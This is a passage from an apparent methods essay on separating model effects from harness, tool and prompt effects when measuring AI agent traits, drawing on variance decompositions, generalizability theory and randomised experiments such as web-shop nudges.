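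The experimenter randomised the sentence correctly in both systems, but did not randomise which model went into which harness. Randomising that as well would produce runs with every combination of model and harness, and the same derivation would then identify the average model effect over the harnesses in the experiment. To call this effect a trait, the experimenter would still have to show that it recurs on other tasks and that the trait's name accurately describes it.

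### Two models and two harnesses

The example of agents A and B shows exactly how identification fails. Call A's model and harness m₁ and h₁, and B's model and harness m₂ and h₂. In a table with models as rows and harnesses as columns, the two systems occupy only the diagonal: m₁ in h₁ skips its tests in 30% of runs, and m₂ in h₂ does so in 10%. Treat these rates as exact, and assume that models and harnesses contribute separately:

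μ(mᵢ, hⱼ) = μ₀ + αᵢ + γⱼ

Here μ₀ is the overall average, αᵢ is the contribution of model i and γⱼ is the contribution of harness j. By convention, the two α's sum to zero, and so do the two γ's. Averaging the two observed rates gives μ₀ = 20%. The only other constraint from the data is α₁ + γ₁ = 10 percentage points, which many pairs of values satisfy, including two that lead to opposite conclusions.

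| | Parameter set P | Parameter set Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model contributions α₁, α₂ | +15, −15 | −5, +5 |
| Harness contributions γ₁, γ₂ | −5, +5 | +15, −15 |
| m₁ in h₁ (observed) | 30% | 30% |
| m₂ in h₂ (observed) | 10% | 10% |
| m₁ in h₂ (not run) | 40% | 0% |
| m₂ in h₁ (not run) | 0% | 40% |
| Model difference α₁ − α₂ | +30 points | −10 points |

Under P, A's model skips its tests far more often than B's. Under Q, A's model is more diligent than B's, and its harness causes the poor result. Since both sets fit the data perfectly, the difference between the models is not identifiable.

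The data do rule out some values, because no rate can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. P and Q are therefore the two extremes, and the model difference must be between −10 and +30 points. Basse and Bojinov call such a set of remaining values an identification region. Without the additive assumption, the average model effect over the two harnesses could be between −40 and +60 points. The assumption narrows the range considerably, but not enough to determine which model is more diligent.

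Statistical software may still report a single number. Suppose a Bayesian analyst gives the model difference and the harness difference independent normal priors, centred on zero and equally wide. The two differences must add up to 20 points, so each is estimated at 10. If the model prior has three times the variance of the harness prior, the estimated model difference becomes 15. More runs of A and B would not correct these estimates, because the split comes from the prior. Hardy and colleagues likewise argue that priors can stabilise weak leaderboard estimates but cannot supply evidence about comparisons that the data do not connect.

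Observing one more cell gives every parameter of the additive model a unique value. Suppose m₁ skips its tests in 25% of runs in h₂. The models then differ by 25 − 10 = 15 points within h₂, and the harnesses differ by 30 − 25 = 5 points for m₁. The additive model therefore predicts 15% for the remaining cell, m₂ in h₁. Running m₂ in h₁ instead would also have been enough.

Hardy and colleagues prove the general rule, which can be stated using a graph. The graph has a point for each model and each harness, and a line between any model and harness that have run together. If model and harness effects add, all differences between models and between harnesses are identifiable when the lines connect every point. Suppose two parameter sets both fit all the observed cells. Wherever there is a line, if the model's value is higher in the second set, the harness's value must be lower by the same amount.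 Because the lines connect every point, every model must shift by the same amount, which leaves the differences between models unchanged. Agents A and B form two separate pieces of the graph, and one extra cell would join them.

This rule makes sparse data usable. Hardy and colleagues apply it to a leaderboard with nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, where many combinations are missing. Nine of the models ran on every benchmark and one scaffold ran on eight of them, so the network is connected. They note that a connected network doesn't guarantee precise estimates, because a comparison that relies on a few shared runs can still be very uncertain.

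**With an interaction, the average model effect can't be identified.** The prediction of 15% for the last cell depends on the additive assumption. Suppose the true rate for m₂ in h₁ is 45%. Then m₁ skips its tests 15 points more often than m₂ in h₂ but 15 points less often in h₁, so the average model effect is zero. An interaction term allows for this, but the equation then has four unknowns and only three observed cells. The average model effect could be anywhere from −27.5 to +22.5 points. The 15-point difference within h₂ can still be identified because both models have run there.

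Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. Hardy and colleagues add effects on the log-odds scale, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes. On that scale, the prediction from the three observed cells is 12.5% for the fourth, not 15%. "No interaction" is therefore a different assumption on each scale, and the data from three cells aren't enough to determine which assumption is right.

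Running the fourth cell gives the average for these two harnesses without any assumption about interactions. Zhang and colleagues call this 2 × 2 grid the minimal valid design, with the task order, execution environment, evaluation script, API parameters and stopping rules held constant. Generalising to all harnesses still requires an argument that these two are representative.

### The assumptions and how to check them

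The experimenter can control some of these conditions, while others need evidence from additional runs. The last row of the table concerns the trait's name, which a study can get wrong even if every other condition holds.

| Assumption | What it licenses | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentation adequacy | Computing the trait score from the log | Rebuild each context from the log and compare it with what the harness sent; log rejected requests separately |
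| Exogenous interventions | Attributing a difference between conditions to the manipulation | Assign conditions with a random number generator and keep the list of assignments |
| Context invariance | Applying a result to other wordings | Test a list of paraphrases chosen before the study |
| Stationarity, over the whole study | Treating all runs as runs of one model | Record versions; repeat a fixed set of prompts at the start and end |
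| Overlap | Separating the model's contribution from the harness's | List which models ran in which harnesses, and check that the network is connected |
| No interference | Treating runs as separate observations | Reset the environment for each run; compare isolated runs with parallel ones |
| Well-defined treatments | Saying what the estimated effect is an effect of | Publish the exact text and software for each condition; compare alternative versions |
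| A scoring rule valid for every model | Comparing scores between models | Have people label a sample from each model, and compare the judge's error rates |
| A rule for interactions | Summarising a model's effect over several harnesses | Run all the combinations, and see whether the model difference changes between harnesses |
| Construct validity | Calling the score "diligence" or "caution" | Test whether the score predicts other behaviour that the trait should produce |

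## How much of an agent's behaviour comes from the model, and how much from the harness, tools and tasks?

Running every model in every harness identifies the average model effect over those harnesses. Two groups did this in 2026 and got opposite results about whether models or harnesses account for more of the variation in scores. In Zhang and colleagues' published scores, the harnesses account for about thirty times as much variation as the models. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) found that their models accounted for more than four times as much as their harnesses.

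Both groups measured whether agents completed their tasks, so their results are only indirect evidence about traits such as diligence. The results do show how much a change of harness can alter observed behaviour, and why estimates of the model's share depend so heavily on what the comparison includes.

### What a variance share measures

Let yᵢⱼ be the mean score of model i in harness j. If every cell of the grid is full, the additive model used for agents A and B fits every score exactly once it has an interaction term, δᵢⱼ:

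yᵢⱼ = μ₀ + αᵢ + γⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μ₀ is the grid's average, αᵢ is model i's average over the harnesses minus μ₀, γⱼ is harness j's average over the models minus μ₀, and δᵢⱼ is the remainder.

The model component, V(M), is the average of the squared α's. The harness component, V(H), and the interaction component, V(MH), are calculated the same way from the γ's and the δ's. The three components add up to the variance of the whole grid because the cross terms cancel. If scores are in percentage points, the components are in squared percentage points.

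These components describe differences among the models and harnesses in the grid, not how much each contributed to a single run. Every action in a trace begins as a model's output, but V(M) would still be zero if all the models had the same average. A harness share of 88% therefore doesn't mean that the harness produces 88% of the behaviour.

### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports where the agent's fix must pass the project's tests. They ran each model twice in each of three harnesses, with at most 50 steps per task.

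The minimal harness, H₁, appends every step to the context, gives long tool descriptions and passes on raw error messages. H₂ summarises old steps and retrieves the relevant ones, shows fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and retries failed calls. H₃ adds a self-check at each step, a detector for repeated actions, and a way to return to an earlier state when something goes wrong. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs.

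| | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Harness's average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

For example, GPT-5.4's score of 55 in H₁ is the sum of 58.11 for the grid average, +0.89 for the model, −4.94 for the harness and +0.94 for the interaction. Doing this for all nine cells gives components of about 16.7 for the harness (88% of the total), 1.8 for the interaction (9%) and 0.6 for the model (3%).

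Zhang and colleagues summarise the grid with a different number, 7.8. They take the variance across harnesses for each model, average it over the models (18.48), and divide by the average variance across models within each harness (2.37). Wang and colleagues prove that both averages contain the interaction. The first is V(H) + V(MH), and the second is V(M) + V(MH):

(16.7 + 1.8) / (0.6 + 1.8) ≈ 7.8

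The ratio of the two main effects is about 30. Adding the interaction to both the numerator and the denominator brings the ratio closer to 1, and a large enough interaction would bring it near 1 however unequal the main effects were. It is safer to report the two main effects and the interaction separately.

In the logs, agents using H₁ often reached a plausible repair and then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke tests that had been passing. H₃'s checks flagged failed edits and test commands that tested nothing. Someone who saw only the H₁ traces might call these models careless about side effects, but the same models looked more careful when the harness reported problems back to them.

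### How much the grid can bear

The model component, V(M), is small partly because Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), while they built the harnesses to differ. If the grid also had a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the other three in every harness, V(M) would rise from 0.6 to about 75, while V(H) would stay at 16.7. Such a model would not refute their claim, which covers only comparable frontier models on long tasks. But restricting the claim in this way largely guarantees a small V(M), so the only open question is whether changing the harness has a sizeable effect.

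On this grid, changing the harness made more difference than changing the model. The harness moved GLM-5.1 by 13 points and each of the other two models by 8.5, whereas the largest gap between models in any one harness was 5 points.

In the run-level scores in the paper's appendix, no cell changed by more than one point between its two runs. If those runs are independent repeats, run-to-run noise contributes only about 0.17 squared points to the variance of a cell mean, which is too little to account for even the model component.

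That agreement is suspiciously close, though. If just ten of the 100 tasks were coin tosses for an agent, its two scores would typically differ by about two points. The published scores imply that the two runs of a cell disagreed on less than one task on average, even though the models used their providers' default settings and could diverge over as many as 50 steps. The paper calls these the "final runs" and says its accounting covers "selected final artifacts", but it doesn't explain how they were selected. The true noise could therefore be larger than the table suggests.

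Rerunning the same tasks also doesn't show how much the scores would change on other tasks. Suppose that on 20 of the 100 tasks, one cell succeeds and the other fails. The gap between their scores would then have a standard error of about 4.5 points across fresh samples of 100 tasks. On that assumption, the harness gaps of 8.5 to 13 points are about two to three standard errors, and none of the gaps between models is much more than one.

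The ranking reversals are weaker evidence than they look. Zhang and colleagues compare each of the three pairs of models across each of the three pairs of harnesses, and in six of the nine comparisons the better model in one harness is the worse one in the other. Six is the maximum possible, because each pair of models can produce at most two reversals. Either the same model leads in all three harnesses, which gives none, or the other model leads in one of them, which gives two. If all three models were equally good and chance alone ordered them in each harness, we would expect 4.5 reversals.

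Two of the six reversals depend on Kimi K2.6 beating GPT-5.4 by half a point in H₂. Those two models tied in H₂ in the first run, which had three strict reversals. The second run had six. The grid is good evidence that harnesses matter for these models, but it doesn't reliably show which model suits which harness.

### Ranking models and ranking systems

A result from three harnesses and 100 tasks is based on a sample of harnesses and a sample of tasks. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological measurement, accounts for both kinds of sampling at once. The researcher chooses the *object of measurement*, in this case the model, and lists the conditions over which the result should hold, in this case tasks and harnesses. Differences between models count as signal if they persist across those conditions, while any advantage that depends on a particular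 task or harness counts as error.

Hardy and colleagues applied the theory to 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Nine make up the sparse leaderboard mentioned earlier, called the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the other 13 come from the Harbor Index, a curated collection of difficult tasks. For one benchmark with nₜ tasks and nₕ harnesses, the reliability of a model ranking is

R = V(M) / [V(M) + V(MT)/nₜ + V(MH)/nₕ + V(E)/(nₜ × nₕ)]

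V(MT) is the interaction between model and task, V(MH) is the interaction between model and harness, and V(E) is everything specific to a single run. R ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' measured standing and the standing they would have over all the tasks and harnesses in question. R omits the main effect of the harness because a harness that raises every model's score equally doesn't change their order.

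As the number of tasks grows without limit, two of the error terms vanish and one remains:

R → V(M) / [V(M) + V(MH)/nₕ]

If each model runs in only one harness, we could measure its performance in that harness exactly by using unlimited tasks, but we still couldn't separate the harness's advantages from the model's own.

If a ranking should also hold across benchmarks, the model's interactions with the benchmark count as error too. Hardy and colleagues estimated all the components on the log-odds scale from the nine Holistic Agent Leaderboard benchmarks. The table shows what these estimates imply for a leaderboard with one benchmark, one harness and 50 tasks.

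| Component | Standard deviation | Variance | Contribution with 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (signal) | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Model × benchmark | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Model × harness | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Model × benchmark × harness | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model × task | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Single run | 1.81 | 3.29 | 0.07 |

The five error terms add up to about 0.78, so R = 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.78) ≈ 0.44. Variation between single runs is by far the largest source of noise, but averaging over 50 tasks has already removed most of it.

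Suppose the experimenter doubles the number of runs per model. Adding 50 tasks raises R only to 0.45, and unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.46. Running the original 50 tasks in a second harness raises it to 0.53. Using more benchmarks helps most. With 450 tasks, R is 0.75 if they are split evenly across nine benchmarks and 0.46 if they all come from one. These calculations treat the estimated components as exact, but some are very uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the model–harness interaction runs from 0.05 to 0.61.

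Hardy and colleagues also fitted each of the nine benchmarks separately, and the reliability of the model ranking on each ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. When they measured whole systems instead, counting differences between harnesses as signal, reliability on the same benchmarks ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore rank complete agents very reliably even when it is a poor guide to which underlying model is better.

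More tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by 0.10 at most. On Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

A further measure, inter-scaffold reliability, estimates how closely the models' results from two randomly chosen harnesses would agree on the same tasks. It ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web, from 0.004 to 0.577, is wide because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Eleven of the leaderboard's 13 harnesses appeared on only one benchmark each, often the one their developers had built them for. The evidence that some model rankings depend on the harness is fairly good, but the exact figure for any one benchmark is unreliable.

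### Why the studies disagree

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, in five released harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. The 107 medical tasks fell into four groups: clinical calculations, questions about long patient histories, work with clinical data files, and administration in a web browser. Each model attempted each task three times in each harness, for a total of 8,025 runs. All the models ran on the same local servers with the same time limit.

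The table compares the three decompositions. The shares in the column for Hardy and colleagues are averages over repeated fits, each of which left out one benchmark-harness combination.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Hardy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Mean score on 100 tasks | Mean score on each group of tasks | Success or failure in single runs |
| Models | 3, nearly equal | 5, of mixed strength | 54 |
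| Harnesses | 3 versions, built to differ | 5 released products | 13 |
| Model | 3% | 58% | 3% |
| Harness | 88% | 12% | 2% |
| Model × harness | 9% | 12% | 1% |
| Tasks and benchmarks | Averaged out | Averaged out | 59% |
| Everything else | Averaged out | 18% | 35% |

The 3% in the first column means something different from the 3% in the last. Task difficulty is the best predictor of whether a single run succeeds. When a researcher compares systems' mean scores on the same tasks, task difficulty no longer contributes to the differences, so the remaining shares grow. Hardy and colleagues could not tell whether models or harnesses had the larger main effect, because each had about a 50% probability of being larger.

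They did find an 84% probability that success on particular tasks depends more on the harness than on the model. Two harnesses can therefore have the same average score but solve different tasks. This means that an apparent trait, such as caution on one set of tasks, may come from how the harness handles those tasks.

The choice of models accounts for much of the gap between the other two columns. Wang and colleagues also calculated Zhang and colleagues' ratio, which treats the interaction the same way in both studies. With all five models, the ratio ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 across the four groups of tasks, so changing the model mattered more in every group. When they kept only three of the models, with the same tasks and harnesses, the ratio rose from 0.18 to 0.82 on the clinical calculations and from 0.64 to 1.45 on the patient histories.

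The choice of harnesses matters as well. H₁ contains a deliberate defect of a kind that released products have presumably fixed, but on public leaderboards, scores can also differ widely between established harnesses. Zhang and colleagues cite results from a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent, a harness built for coding, and 34% in a general-purpose one.

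The harness's effect also depends on the tasks. In Wang and colleagues' study, its share of the variance was largest, at 25%, on the patient histories, which were longer than the models' context windows. On the clinical data files, almost every pairing of model and harness failed almost every task, so 40% of the variance was between repeated runs of the same pairing.

### Harnesses that make the decisions

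In Wang and colleagues' study, much of the harness's effect was on whether the agent answered at all. For the clinical calculations and patient histories, they compared the harnesses' answer rates with their scores on the questions that every harness had answered. In nine of ten comparisons, the answer rates differed more than the scores, with gaps in answer rate of up to 54 percentage points. In eight of the ten, the scores differed by only 2 to 6 points.

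Qwen3.6-35B-A3B hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs in the ZeroClaw harness, but usually produced an answer in Codex and Claude Code. A researcher who judged the model's reliability by counting unanswered questions would therefore have reached different conclusions depending on the harness.

*The double measurement confound in agent benchmarks* (2026) concerns the extreme case. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, a score reflects the model only if the harness leaves the decisions to the model. Suppose a harness runs the test suite itself whenever the model signals that it has finished. Every model in that harness will have a testing rate of 100%. A variance decomposition would correctly give a model component of zero, but this would not be evidence that the models are equally diligent, because none of them could skip the tests.

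Even with a full grid, averaging over harnesses gives a meaningful estimate of a model's diligence only if those harnesses let the model choose how diligently to act. Adding harnesses that enforce diligence would shrink the average difference between models towards zero.

### Separate scores for model and harness

*Agent Psychometrics*, by Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), gives the model and the harness an ability score each. Zhang and colleagues describe the two as independent components within item response theory, the family of statistical models that examiners use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty together. In the simplest version,

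log-odds of success = model's ability + harness's ability − task's difficulty

This is the additive model again, so it can predict the result of an untested pairing, but it cannot represent two models switching order.

Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of leaderboards that they say agrees with theirs about the importance of the harness. It supports only part of their position, because they also argue that the interaction between model and harness is too large to ignore, and separate ability scores for each work best when that interaction is small. The results from their own nine-cell grid are mixed. An additive fit captures about 90% of the variance, but nearly all of that comes from the harness. The interaction is three times the size of the model component, so the additive fit is poor at ranking models within a given harness, which is what a comparison of models needs.

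Wang and colleagues found model and harness effects that were easier to tell apart, but the leading harness changed from model to model, even within one group of tasks. The gap between the best and second-best harness was clearly different from zero in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task group.

### Changing only the tools

All these harness effects include some tool effects. When Zhang and colleagues moved from H₁ to H₂, they cut the number of tools and shortened the tool descriptions, but they also changed the context and error handling. Separating the tool effects from the others requires an experiment that changes only the tools and keeps the rest of the harness fixed.

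Two cases collected by Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving an agent more tools can help or hurt its performance. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, adding a search assistant called WarpGrep to an otherwise identical set-up raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the software company Vercel removed 13 of its agent's 15 tools, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%, according to the company's own account of its product.

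Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled test, using a small harness they built with mechanisms they could switch off one at a time. Normally the harness lists every tool with its description and argument format. In the altered version, the model has to search for a tool and then run it through a general-purpose command. The tools and their code, the model, the tasks and the budget stay the same.

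Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did no worse on the clinical calculations but used three times as many tokens. In 95 of 96 runs it found a tool and then tried to call it directly by name, which the harness rejected. On the patient histories its score fell by 14 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5 across the three repeats. GPT-OSS-120B scored 4 to 15 points lower on all four groups of tasks, but for three of them the standard deviation was about as large as the drop, or larger.

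This experiment varies how the harness presents the tools, not what the tools can do. A tool can affect a run through its description, which is in the context before the model calls anything, and through its results. Rewriting a tool's code while leaving its description alone would isolate the effect of its results. Adding or removing a tool, as in the WarpGrep and Vercel cases, changes both, and may alter the behaviour of a model that never calls the tool.

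Another switch bears more directly on a trait. The harness has a planning tool and shows the model its current plan at every step. Wang and colleagues removed the tool, its instructions and the displayed plan. On the browser tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's median run then fell from 176.5 steps to 63, and its score dropped by 18 points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on the same tasks did not clearly change.

GPT-OSS-120B would look persistent if the plan were in its context, and would seem to give up early if it weren't. Neither description fits the model on its own. Its recurring tendency may be to persist when a plan is in the context.

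### Is the separation artificial?

One might object that it makes no sense to ask for the model's share of an agent's behaviour, because nobody deploys a model without a harness and developers tune the two together. Zhang and colleagues discuss this objection and mention a harness that scored lower with another model than with the one its makers had tuned it around. On this view, the whole system is the only real subject, and the model effect is an average over pairings of model and harness that may never exist.

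Zhang and colleagues agree that this describes deployment, but they reply that people read benchmark scores as rankings of models and use them to decide which models to fund and develop. Anyone comparing models this way needs to isolate the model's contribution, even if doing so is artificial.

The reply shows that people want the quantity, but not that it exists in a useful form. A better test is whether a model's performance in some harnesses helps to predict its performance in others. If interactions between model and harness dominated, it would not, and the objection would be right in practice. The result varies by benchmark. Inter-scaffold reliability was high on CORE-Bench Hard, so it makes sense to call one model better than another there. It was low on Online-Mind2Web, where the available harnesses give little support for saying so.

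Hardy and colleagues also checked their estimated model effects against four benchmarks they had not used to fit them. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. After removing harness and benchmark effects, they found that the model effects had an average τ of 0.79 with the outside rankings, compared with 0.46 for plain average scores. The model effects agreed better with the outside rankings on all four benchmarks, as one would expect if something about a model's success carries over from one system to the next. However, only 6 to 20 models overlapped with each benchmark, and the advantage was not statistically conclusive on any of them. Nobody has yet run the equivalent check for diligence or caution.

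## What does a randomised change to the prompt, tools or environment establish?

Researchers estimate variance shares by swapping whole models and harnesses. An experimenter can also keep both fixed and change one thing that the agent reads, such as a price on a web page. Random or balanced assignment then identifies the average effect of that change on that system, but inferring something about the model from that effect is harder.

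### Agents in a web shop

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, software that sits between a website and an agent. ABxLab edits each page before the agent sees it, so researchers can show the agent a different price or an extra sales line without changing the shop's own records.

In the main experiment, the agent starts with two product pages open and an instruction to add the best product to the cart. The two products come from the same category, with ratings at most 10 percentage points apart and prices within 50% of each other. Cherep and colleagues combined 50 pairs with ten sales lines, or nudges, such as "This product is a best seller!" They ran each combination with no nudge, with the nudge on the first product and with the nudge on the second, for 1,500 trials per model. They then repeated the experiment on pairs with identical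 ratings, and again on those same pairs with the prices edited to match. In total, they ran more than 80,000 trials across 17 models.

The table shows five of the models, along with 30 people who made 50 choices each in the original version. Each number is the change, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing a product when it has the feature at the top of the column.

| | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged | Nudged, equal ratings | Nudged, equal ratings and prices |
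|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | – | – |

For the people, only the nudge effect was clearly different from zero.

The nudge effects have the firmest causal basis. Each product in a pair carries the nudge equally often, so a product's own merits cannot explain why agents choose it more often with the nudge than without. Ratings and prices mostly came from the shop's catalogue, so a higher-rated product may also have a better description. The third version of the experiment was a check on this for prices. With equal ratings, GPT-5 favoured the cheaper product by 75.5 points. When the prices were also equal, the product that had been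 cheaper had no clear advantage with any of the 17 models, so they had been responding to the price itself. Cherep and colleagues did not edit the ratings in the same way, so the rating effects could still reflect other differences between the products.

### Is susceptibility to nudges a trait?

All 17 models ran in the same harness, so the differences between them are fixed-harness effects. The size of these differences still depends on how else the products differ. When products had equal ratings but unequal prices, nudges moved Claude Sonnet 4 by 22 points more than GPT-5. When the same pairs had equal prices, the gap was under 3 points. GPT-5 seems to have made most choices by price when prices differed, so nudges had little effect on it until the prices matched.

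GPT-4.1 Nano did not respond to nudges because it chose the product it viewed first so consistently (an effect of about 90 points) that nothing else could noticeably change its choice. Its lack of response therefore doesn't show that it is hard to persuade.

In a follow-up with six models, a single sentence saying that the user distrusts expert recommendations nearly eliminated the nudge effect. Telling agents that the user values such recommendations made them follow the nudge almost every time. If susceptibility to nudges is a trait of these models, it appears when they haven't been told what the user cares about.

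Cherep and colleagues call the agents "strongly biased choosers". Bias implies a standard of correct choice, and an instruction to pick the "best" product doesn't supply one. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a better offer, and a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter, the most effective of the ten nudges, is some evidence of quality. But the free second item shifted choices by 37 points on average even for durable goods such as mirrors, where a second one is worth little. The order effects are harder to defend, because the order in which an agent happens to view two tabs carries no information about the products. When the products had equal ratings, 13 of the 17 models had a clear order effect, and 12 of those favoured the product they viewed second.

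### Variables that the prompt leaves out

A model can infer more from a randomised change than the experimenter intended. For example, a sentence about frequent audits might lead it to treat the code as safety-critical. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrated this with simulated customers. They varied the price of each of 40 supermarket products from zero to twice its normal level and had GPT-4o mini fill in blanks about the customer's situation. As the product's price rose, GPT-4o mini filled in higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a longer time until the expiry date.

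These correlations are reasonable in ordinary life, where an expensive cola suggests an expensive shop, but they spoil an experiment that is supposed to change only one price. When Gui and Toubia asked whether the customer would buy, the simulated purchase rate rose with the price and then fell, whereas among about 1,000 real respondents it fell as the price rose.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. A prompt that gives a price of $4.99 could be asking for either of two probabilities:

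P(purchase | do(price = 4.99)) or P(purchase | price = 4.99)

The "do" means that somebody sets the price, so its usual causes no longer affect it. In the second expression, the price happens to be $4.99, so it carries information about the shop and its customers. If the two expressions have different correct values, no model can get both right from the same prompt. Which one a given model estimates is an empirical question, and GPT-4o mini's demand curve suggests that it estimates the second.

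One remedy is to state more of the background. Adding demographic details brought the simulated demand curve closer to the human one. But when Gui and Toubia also stated the price of a competing drink, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor. They gave the competitor's price too much weight because it was mentioned, an effect known as focalism. As Gui and Toubia expanded each customer's description from 14 characteristics to 30, the error against human choices first shrank and then grew.

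Their preferred remedy is unblinding, which means telling the model that the price is drawn at random and from what range. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the purchase probability fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still large. The unblinded prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, so some of the improvement may come from the new role. Lin adds that announcing the experiment can alter the psychological process that the simulation is supposed to reproduce.

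Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, looked for the same problem in newer models and in conversations. Their simulated users, each with a fixed age and sex, talked to an agent that either praised or disparaged a book or film. The researchers then asked about characteristics that no conversation could change, such as race. Statisticians call these negative control outcomes, because any difference between the conditions is a warning sign. The measure of difference was the total variation distance,

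TVD = ½ Σ |P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L)|

where z runs over the possible answers, A is the condition and L is the stated persona. It is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both conditions and 1 if they never overlap.

Most models showed substantial distances, but GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B showed very little in the film experiment. Adding characteristics to the persona often reduced the distance, although generic ones such as income and education sometimes increased it at first. Questions tailored to the experiment worked better than these generic characteristics.

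Small samples inflate this measure, as Lin, Yun and colleagues acknowledge. They ran most personas 30 times per condition, but used five runs per condition for Gemini 3 Flash. If a two-way characteristic splits evenly, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.10 with 30 runs and about 0.25 with five. A fuller persona also makes the answers more uniform, which reduces the distance due to chance, so part of the decline may not reflect less drift. The estimated effects of the conversation also changed as the persona filled out, and then levelled off. Their explanation fits this pattern, but focalism could also produce it.

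### What carries over to agents

Part of this problem disappears when the subject is a shopping agent itself, because there is no customer whose history it could get wrong. If the agent treats a low price as a sign of poor quality, that inference is part of how it responds to prices, and the randomised estimate rightly includes it.

The difficulty of interpreting the effect does carry over. In the linter experiment that Koley and Thiruvengadam outline, a high stated price for the tool may lead the model to infer that the whole project is short of money and to rush all its work. It would then call the linter less often, and a researcher might mistake this for sensitivity to the price of tools.

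Negative controls can also help. Reading files is free in every condition, so the number of files the agent reads before its first edit should not depend on the linter's price. If that number falls too, the sentence about cost has changed more than the experimenter intended. The researcher can also ask the model about the project's budget, as long as the question goes into a separate copy of the conversation. Lin, Yun and colleagues used separate copies to keep their questions from influencing one another.

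These remedies still have drawbacks. Stating that the budget is ample may make the agent think about budgets. Unblinding is a bigger problem with agents than with simulated customers, because it tells the subject that it is in an experiment, which may itself change its behaviour. Charging for the tool without describing the charge in advance probably leaves less room for unintended inferences at the start, but the agent then learns the price only when it is charged.

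### Paraphrases, option order and tool names

Context invariance requires that harmless changes do not affect the measured trait. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of what agents do when they have freedom and no set task, includes a small test in which two small models received reworded prompts with the same meaning. Llama-3.1-8B produced a file or other artifact in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording. In an education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another.

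The test had only 80 runs across two models and four rewordings, about ten per pairing, so the smaller differences may be noise. A swing from 0% to 100% is hard to attribute to chance. Llama still produced artifacts under every wording, while Qwen's rate was 30% or lower in 15 of 16 conditions. The data therefore support the claim that Llama produces more artifacts than Qwen, but not a particular rate for either model.

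Larger models are not reliably more stable when a problem is reworded or rearranged. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on reasoning problems rewritten in eight ways, such as by paraphrasing them or reordering the facts. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave invariant responses 79.6% of the time and was one of the smaller ones.

Rephrasing a prompt disrupts an agent more when the task allows more freedom. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that most models recover well from tool errors and timeouts but cope less well with rephrased prompts. It compared τ-bench, where an agent handles customer requests with a limited set of tool calls, with GAIA, where it answers open-ended questions. A rephrased instruction still leads to much the same calls in τ-bench, but in GAIA a slightly different reading can start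 an entirely different web search, and later steps build on it. Tests of diligence or caution need tasks where the agent has a choice, so they will tend to resemble GAIA more.

Tool names are another surface feature, and *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a way to vary them without changing the tools or the task. A layer of software shows the agent a synonym, such as "find" for "search", and translates the agent's calls back before they reach the environment. If the agent uses the old name anyway, it gets an error, which shows that it is repeating names from its training rather than reading the descriptions.

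### When is a change harmless?

Calling a rewording harmless because the score did not move would be circular, so researchers need a criterion that does not involve the score.

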